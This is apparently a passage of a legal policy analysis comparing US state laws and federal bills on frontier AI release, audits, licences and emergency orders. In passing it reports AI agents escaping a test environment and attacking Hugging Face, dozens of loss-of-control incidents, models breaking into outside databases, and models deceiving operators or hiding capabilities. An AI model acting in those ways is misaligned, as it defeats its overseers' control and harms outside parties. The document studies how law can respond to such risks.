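| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |

The ownership statement is the only requirement in the table that is worded as a ban. The Illinois Senate's engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides that no large developer "may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current statement on file. New York's wording is nearly identical. In form, this is a condition on deployment that also covers training, but a company meets it by naming its owners, offices and contacts and paying a fee.

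A drafter could write a stronger version of this requirement. Both states let the administering office decide what the statement must contain, so an office might try to add a summary of safety tests. A company would probably object that the legislature meant the statement to be a business registration. Even if the office won, neither law lets it reject a complete statement because the test results were poor.

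The Illinois audit requirement is the largest addition to California's model, and it remained in the signed law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer "substantially complied", and describes any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

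An audit of this kind covers the past year, so a model could be on sale for months before anyone examined its release. The auditor also checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

### The condition a developer writes for itself

All three laws penalize a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk, releasing such a model is therefore unlawful. The effect resembles a risk condition on release, except that the developer chooses the threshold, the tests and the safeguards.

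Some frameworks do contain such promises. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to release a model rated "high" risk until it has put safeguards in place. That commitment was voluntary before 2026, but California's attorney general can now sue if the company breaks it.

A developer can also change its release rule. Under all three laws, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this lets it relax its release rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish both documents on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old rule applies until the new one is published, because the developer must comply with its published framework. The statutes don't settle the point, but a drafter could do so by providing that any change that loosens a release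 rule takes effect only 60 days after publication.

On launch day, the final outside evaluation of the $300 million model from the earlier sections is only half finished. What the developer must do depends first on its revenue. If that is below $500 million, the company needs no framework. It can publish the basic facts and launch, even though its model can help novices toward a biological weapon when the safeguards are off.

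If revenue is above $500 million, the answer depends on what the company wrote. The framework wording below is invented.

| Framework wording | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|
| "We will not release a model until outside experts finish testing its safeguards." | The launch breaks the framework |
| "We will seek outside testing where appropriate." | The launch is probably lawful |
| "Our safety committee must find the remaining risk acceptable." | The launch is lawful if the committee did so |
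| The first wording, relaxed the day before launch | Disputed, for the reason given above |

In the second and third cases, the law still requires the company to state to what extent outside evaluators were involved and forbids it to mislead the public about the risk, so it could not lawfully imply that the experts had finished. Customers and journalists would learn that testing was under way, but only once the model was on sale.

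The first wording is the most protective but also the easiest to break, so a company's lawyers have a reason to replace its dates and thresholds with words like "appropriate". Publication discourages this, because rivals, researchers and employees can see when a promise gets weaker. The strength of that pressure depends on whether anyone outside the company reads successive versions.

If a developer broke its framework, SB 53 would not automatically stop the launch. The act lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty for the breach but does not mention an injunction, although it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

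### OpenAI's disputes in 2026

The first public argument over such a promise began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity but would treat the model as High as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

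OpenAI denied any violation. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

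Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

The critics' best point is about timing. OpenAI could have amended the framework first and published its reasons, as SB 53 provides. It was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about misalignment. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but it relied on proxies to conclude that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary. These points don't prove a breach, since a court might accept OpenAI's reading of its own document. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for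 a company that misreads its framework in good faith.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the model stayed on the market. Whether or not its interpretation of the law was correct, the developer had been able to apply it at launch without needing anyone else's agreement.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that month that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework required, this time for large-scale internal use.

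California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. A condition on public release would not have prevented this attack, because the models involved had not been released.

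Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, officials learned of the rest by investigating rather than from OpenAI's public disclosures. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report many of them, since loss of control without death or injury usually falls outside the law's definition of an incident.

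### Why California chose disclosure

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report from a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to CSIS, the report, published in June 2025, presented transparency as a way to advance research on frontier AI safety. The report also proposed that independent experts test models.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the amendments built on the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Following the group's report also had a practical advantage, because the governor who had vetoed Wiener's last bill had asked for the report and would find it hard to reject a bill based on its advice.

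The argument for requiring disclosure starts from a lack of evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": if legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public stays exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, which government bodies then check. AEI likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

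Like Anthropic's 2024 argument about immature science, this is a stronger case against prescribed tests than against a ban like SB 1047's.

California's act relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Legislators dropped the outside evaluator from the bill before enacting it. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and employees who assess risk are protected if they report a danger. The act neither lets the state test models nor requires developers to pay for independent testing. Illinois went further by requiring an audit of compliance.

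Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. By August 2026, even OpenAI was arguing that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

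Legislators acknowledged that disclosure was not enough. They wrote in the act's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they left that care to the developers. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, write that it should not be the "final chapter". They also report that risks which were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, including models that broke into outside databases. This evidence weakens the case for requiring only disclosure, which rested on how little anyone knew. In August 2024, Anthropic gave two years as the earliest point for more prescriptive rules, and those two years have now passed.

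### Other state bills

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the prominent bills since have followed it. New York's RAISE Act appears to be the only state bill of 2025 or 2026 that passed a legislature with a ban on releasing dangerous models. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, so a less prominent one may have contained a similar ban and died in committee.

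CSIS groups Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 with the light-touch laws. Michigan's bill would require outside audits, but it was not close to final approval in June 2026, and CSIS warns that the audit requirement could be cut, as the outside evaluator requirement was cut from SB 53. The Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they had used a third party. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit one of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

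Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up a licensing system for independent organizations that verify AI developers' safety work, but not for the models themselves. The version enacted in 2026 only requires a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A rival Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would have limited the liability of developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report. They would have been liable for critical harms only if they caused them intentionally or recklessly, not through carelessness alone. SB 315 contains no such limit and leaves existing legal remedies in place.

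## Requiring a federal licence or evaluation: proposals from 2023 to 2025

Unlike the three state laws, several early federal proposals would have made release depend on a government decision about the model. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of senators and an advocacy group each proposed requiring frontier developers to obtain a federal licence or permit. By late 2025 both groups of senators had introduced bills, but neither bill required a licence.

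### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, announced their framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text, preserved in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body would have had the power to audit applicants.

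The licence therefore depended on how the company ran its safety work. A company with a sound testing programme could apparently have kept its licence and released a model that did badly in the tests.

The framework had no compute threshold, so its licence would have covered more companies than the later bills. GPT-4, for example, is not among the three models that Epoch AI lists above 10^26 operations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define its terms before anyone could license AI firms.

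At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal answered colleagues who thought existing law was enough by saying that Congress had written specific rules for cars and medical devices even though it already had general consumer protection laws. He invited criticism of the framework and hoped to have legislation by the end of the year (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). A year later the subcommittee was preparing for its sixth AI hearing of that Congress (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*), and the licence was still only a proposal. A separate group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, left most of the work of writing an AI bill to the committees (National Journal, *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework,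 but legislation remains far away*).

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy and research group in Washington, published a complete model bill on 9 April 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk themselves. The bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue permits.

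According to *RTFB*, thezvi's section-by-section reading, the bill initially sorted systems by training compute. Developers had no duties for systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Above that threshold, they had to register their training plans and test the system every month, and they had to stop training and report to the agency if it scored 80% on certain benchmarks. Developers needed permits for any system that was near the frontier or had a capability that could pose major security risks.

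The proposal required separate permits for hardware, training, holding model weights and deployment. A deployment permit covered one version of a model and one set of users, and a company had to apply again if either changed substantially. Three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days, using a scoring system that the agency would write. A company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Low-risk uses, such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, had a fast-track form of less than two pages.

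The president could also have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier work. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian tech legislation he had read in his career. Green-Lowe replied for the Center in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

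The Center's 2025 redraft was narrower. It exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and required independent auditors to confirm a model's safeguards before a new federal office could issue a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

The 2024 draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post quoting Politico Pro. The Center also named no sponsors for the redraft, which it offered as a resource for lawmakers.

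### S. 5616: a review in place of a licence

A week after the Center's first draft, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed their own licence. Under their framework, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), developers would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license" before releasing a frontier model. Licences would be tiered by risk, so the developer of a low-risk model could publish its weights, while a riskier model might be released only to vetted customers.

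Maggie Hassan had joined the group by 19 December 2024, when it introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, and the licence had gone. One of the sponsors, Jerry Moran, said they had drafted the bill after hearing from the tech industry and government, but they did not explain this change. The U.S. Senate text sets out a review instead:

1. Within a year of enactment, a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department designs a standard test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
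2. The developer runs the test itself, then sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The Under Secretary who heads the office may open a review and ask for more material. The review must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice.
4. If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, and must tell the developer within five days.
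5. The developer may request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" in their announcement, the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill has no such clause, but its structure has much the same effect. Section 9 bars deployment of a model only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited it. A developer could run the test, submit the notice and launch the next day, before the office had decided whether to open a review. The Secretary could have closed this gap through regulations setting timelines for the notice, which the bill allowed.

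S. 5616 combined a testing condition with a blocking power, although it looked like an approval condition because models were reviewed before release. To be one, it would need to say that nobody may deploy a model until the review ends or the 90 days run out.

The bill's definition of a covered model was also flawed, because it included only models "accessible to users in the United States", and a model awaiting its first release is not yet accessible to anyone outside the company. A court would probably read the phrase as covering models intended for US users, but the bill should have said so explicitly. The test also measured risk against what a person could do without any covered model. Californian legislators had fixed much the same faulty baseline in SB 1047 six months earlier.

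In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. They did not, and the bill forbids the office to require tests for any risk outside its list.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists the introduction as the bill's only action. Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the president of an advocacy group called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress".

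### S. 2938: an evaluation that nobody has to pass

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The Energy Department would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment, and developers would have to participate, but the bill would not create a licensing body.

#### Who is covered

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies would cross that threshold, and only Congress could approve a new one. To keep such a threshold from becoming outdated, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested looking at developers with at least $100 million in total compute spending.

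Under the Senate text, a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start training a system for commercial use. The duty to participate could therefore begin months before release, and the department could ask for the weights of a model that only the company's staff were using. The bar on deployment, however, applies only to access outside the company.

Covered developers also include anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system, a phrase the bill does not define. A start-up that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a large published model might have to join the programme before it could share the result.

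#### What the developer hands over

On request, a developer must give the department whatever it needs to run the programme, which may include:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- the weights
- the interface engine or other software that implements the system
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The bill sets no deadline for answering a request and does not require the department to protect trade secrets or guard the weights. S. 5616 at least required its office to write procedures for proprietary information. A drafter who gives a government body access to weights should specify how securely it must keep them, or require the testers to work on the developer's own servers.

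#### What the programme does

The programme would offer classified testing, including attempts by expert teams to get around a model's safeguards, and would arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, a model's attempts to deceive its operators, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Loss of control covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100. This broad definition does little harm while the tests only gather data, but nearly every model would fail if Congress later made it a pass mark.

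#### Whether a bad result stops release

Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only that the person participate and supply material. If a model tested badly, the department could describe the danger in its report, recommend safeguards and inform Congress, but it could not order the developer to change or withhold the model.

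Press coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and referred to "government clearance", but the bill contains neither. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, came closer by writing that developers must submit systems for testing before deployment. The press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), was the most accurate, saying that developers must submit product information before deployment.

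The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define "participate". If the Secretary of Energy decided that a developer had not participated until its tests were finished, section 4(b) would bar release until then, with no time limit. Repeated requests for material could have the same effect, since a developer that launched without answering them would be out of compliance and liable to daily fines. The developer could argue in court that the material was not "necessary", but would probably delay the launch in the meantime.

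*Review* (2025), from the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. The bill gives that view some support, since it would require the Secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, including certification and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a licence in their 2023 framework, but their bill left licensing to a report that Congress could ignore.

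The bill's dates also need fixing. The bar on deployment would apply from enactment and has no end date, but the programme might not open for 90 days and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Read literally, the bill would forbid all covered deployments before the programme opened and after it ended, because no developer could participate in it then. A court would probably avoid that result, but a drafter should make the bar start and end with the programme. The bill also lacks an exemption for models already on the market, which the Center for AI Policy had included in its 2024 draft.

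#### The $300 million model

The invented model from the earlier sections used 3 × 10^26 operations, so S. 2938 covers it. Its final outside evaluation is half finished on launch day. The developer can still launch if it is participating in the programme and has answered every request, even if the department's own testers have already got the weapon instructions out of the model. But if the department asked for the training data last week and the developer refused, the launch is unlawful, however good the safeguards are.

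The other proposals give different answers.

| Proposal | Who decides on the release | Launch of the $300 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer, once licensed | Probably allowed if the company keeps up its testing programme |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | A panel of three officials | Barred until the panel grants a permit |
| Romney group's framework, 2024 | A federal oversight body | Barred until licensed, perhaps for vetted customers only |
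| S. 5616, 2024 | The developer, unless the Under Secretary prohibits release | Allowed after the official test and notice |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | A federal office, after an independent audit | Exempt if the developer spends less than $1 billion on training |
| S. 2938, 2025 | The developer, while it complies | Allowed |

#### Progress in the Senate

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the senators introduced S. 2938 while the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Hawley described the bill's purpose modestly, as ensuring that Congress and the public "can be better informed about potential risks". The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, on which neither sponsor sat.

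Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of that committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her cosponsorship might be enough to get the bill considered, but industry opposition might still stop it. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page, still showed the referral as the only action.

### The argument over licensing

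Supporters of licensing want someone without a stake in the launch to judge the model before it can hurt anyone. When the Center for AI Policy published its 2025 draft, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that companies could deploy any model "regardless of the danger it creates for public safety", and that a permit would put "a second pair of eyes" on the largest systems. Outside review would address a weakness in the risk conditions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which left that judgment to the developer. The case for review before release is also a reply to Anthropic's 2024 argument for deterrence, since a lawsuit after a biological attack cannot undo the deaths.

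The outside reviewer has to be competent, but the bills provided little money for that. S. 5616 authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. S. 2938 provides no new funding, yet it calls for the Energy Department to match the skills of sophisticated attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release binds developers only to the extent that the agency can carry it out. Even the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft allowed for its panels being too short-staffed to meet the 60-day deadline.

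So few models exceed 10^26 operations that a small office could concentrate on them, and the Center's 2024 draft would have let the agency pay staff well above normal government rates. Under S. 5616, the office could also choose which test results to review, but this reduces the staff needed by trusting the developer to run the test properly.

Critics also worry about delay, which varies greatly between the proposals. Under the Center's 2024 draft, every high-concern model would have had to wait for a decision, possibly at four stages. S. 5616 would have delayed only the models that the Under Secretary prohibited, but their wait could have lasted 280 days, counting a first review, a second review, an appeal and five days for each notice of results. A backlog could have added more, because the first 90 days would not have started until the office accepted the developer's notice.

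A licence is meant to cause some delay. The developer of the $300 million model needs only a few more weeks to finish its evaluation, so a 60-day decision would add little delay beyond the test it had already chosen to run. The delay is harder to justify for a harmless model in the same queue.

A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. Under the 2024 draft, panels would have scored an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation", all of which new companies tend to lack. thezvi, who supported most of the draft's aims, warned that this could keep out newcomers or let officials punish a company they disliked. In the same essay, thezvi gives the best defense of discretion, which is that a company can satisfy a fixed rule on paper while defeating its purpose, so rules that leave no room for judgment have to be much stricter. Exempting small developers based on their spending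 is simpler, and the Center did so in 2025, but its $1 billion threshold would also exempt dangerous models such as the $300 million one.

Publishing weights conflicts most directly with a permit system. thezvi calculated that an open model would fail five of the 2024 draft's eight criteria for deployment, because its developer cannot trace, monitor or shut down other people's copies. The draft required panels to weigh the benefits of open development and barred automatic refusals, but a panel that applied the criteria honestly would still have refused most dangerous open models. That result is acceptable to the draft's supporters but not to supporters of open models.

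The Romney group's tiers offered a better compromise, since officials could have allowed an app while forbidding publication of the model's weights. S. 5616 dropped the tiers and gave the Under Secretary no express power to make that distinction. S. 2938 is the most permissive toward open models, since a participating developer could publish the weights of a model that the department had just found dangerous.

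Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 draft "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it takes place. thezvi replied mainly that such critics object to every bill, which does not answer the legal point. The objection is stronger against a ban on publishing weights, where a developer could argue that releasing code is speech, than against a rule on selling access to a service. Short deadlines, written reasons and quick access to a court would make any licence easier to defend.

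Those protections also matter to companies that oppose licensing, because the government may intervene without a licensing law. LawAI wrote that in one 2026 intervention, federal officials scrambled to use legal powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

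## Giving federal officials power to block or correct: the bills of 2026

Most of the 2026 federal proposals would let developers release a model without permission but give an official or a court the power to intervene. Their sponsors began in June by proposing audits with no clear consequence. By November they were proposing orders that could suspend a model or require a company to correct its safeguards.

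### Allowed or barred by default

If officials only have the power to block a release, release is allowed by default, because the developer may go ahead when they do nothing. Under a licence, release is barred by default and the developer has to wait for officials to approve it.

When an office has too few staff to examine every model, the default determines whether unexamined models are held back or released. Suppose developers finish three frontier models a month and officials can examine only two. If release is barred by default, the queue grows by one model a month, and some of the delayed models are harmless. If release is allowed by default, one unexamined model a month reaches the public, and it may be dangerous. Officials who are unsure about a model will also tend to do nothing, so the default often determines whether it is released.

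A drafter can combine the two with a waiting period. An invented example would read: "A developer shall notify the Secretary 30 days before deploying a frontier model, and may deploy it after that period unless the Secretary has ordered otherwise." The developer has to wait 30 days, and officials have to issue an order if they want more time. Neither the June nor the July House text has such a notice period.

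### June: audits with no clear consequence

The Great American AI Act draft combined disclosure with outside audits and allowed release by default. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, to examine their safety work every six months. The head of CAISI could have ordered extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model. Government testing was voluntary.

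*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have had the auditor judge the developer's safeguards by weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, the same test the FRONTIER Act later used.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, pointed out that the draft did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalize a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but a developer that properly hired an auditor and provided its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice. CAISI might have filled the gap by regulation, but Bullock thought courts would be wary of such a broad reading and preferred an express power in the statute. Trahan's office signaled that it might add one.

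One safety group objected that the plan did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported. Bullock responds to such complaints that the federal government needs time to build expertise, and the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI to start. An agency can't help much during a disaster if it only begins hiring afterward. But Bullock also thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, mainly because of its effect on state laws.

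The hypothetical $300 million model could have gone on sale under this draft with its final outside evaluation half finished. Its developer would have had to publish a report by launch, unless its revenue was $50 million or less, because the draft did not count a company that small as a frontier developer.

### July: emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is in addition to the audits, reports and frameworks mentioned in news summaries of the bill. Release is still allowed by default, since the Secretary "may" act but is not required to.

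An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and gives the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip this step by explaining why in writing.
2. The Secretary serves a provisional order. It binds the developer at once and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of receiving the application.
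4. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal.

The timetable is tight for the government. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and release is again allowed by default. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

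At the expedited hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill does not define. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary picked. In court, the burden shifts to the developer, who must show that the final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

No court may review a provisional order until a final one is issued, unless the developer argues that the power itself is unconstitutional. A company that thinks the Secretary misread a test result could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge heard its objection. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) stresses that the Secretary must rescind an order once the risk has passed.

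Under Section 8, the Secretary could bar particular customers, uses or channels of access, or allow deployment only while certain safeguards are in place. An order could therefore permit an app but forbid publication of the weights, a distinction that S. 5616 did not expressly allow. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It does not bind third parties who have already downloaded the weights and are acting on their own.

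#### Weak points in section 8

The power depends heavily on the Secretary, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Bullock wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A Secretary who shared that view could leave section 8 unused for years, and one who disliked a company could act against it for 45 days on weak evidence.

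The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any scientific methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. A drafter should require the Secretary to publish the methods first, by a deadline.

Officials might also learn of a danger too late. Only verification organizations have a duty to alert the Secretary, and they must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But only a "very large" developer must have a verification organization, meaning a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The requirement to have one starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, so it never takes effect if the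 Under Secretary licenses none.

The bill requires all frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a bad result in laboratory testing does not count as an incident. It leaves out the whistleblower protections and CAISI funding that were in the June draft. It also does not expressly give the Commerce Department power to test models itself.

The gap that Bullock found in June had narrowed by July but remained. The verification organization must report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the organization has seven more days to give its opinion on the response. The penalties cover failures to hire, report and give access, but not a refusal to correct the safeguards.

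One line in the bill might allow more. It requires the Under Secretary's licensing rules to include "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But those rules are about verification organizations, so a court could decide that the organizations, not the developers, must take the corrective action. The sponsors' summary also calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would make a broad reading harder to defend.

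#### The $300 million model under section 8

If the developer is below the bill's spending threshold, it needs no framework, audit or verification organization. It still has to publish a report by launch day, but the report only has to list risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework. Since this developer has no framework, it could arguably leave out the weapons tests. The Secretary might never learn of the problem unless an evaluator or an employee reported it.

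If one does, the Secretary could argue that the model has the capability now and that nobody has finished checking the safeguards that contain it, since only the risk has to be imminent, not the harm. A sensible order would suspend the launch until the experts finished. They need only a few more weeks, so the evaluation might well be over before the Secretary had to rule on the hearing. A provisional order could thus cause the delay that a testing condition would have imposed at the start.

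#### Section 8 as the only route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors had a recent example from June, when, as Bullock describes, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model from the public. The limit would cover only actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on such a risk, so an administration could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as ordinary espionage.

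The clause would conflict with another House bill from the same week. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under this bill, too, companies could release models unless the government blocked them. If Congress passed both bills, the department could not use its power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's text expressly referred to section 8.

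The House sent the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described it as a "national, risk-based framework" with duties tiered by developer size.

### September: a duty of care in the Senate

Meanwhile, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating a Senate bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. They did not, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

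The terms are known only from press reports. Stan, summarizing a Reuters story based on accounts from two Senate aides and other people close to the talks, described two main parts. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

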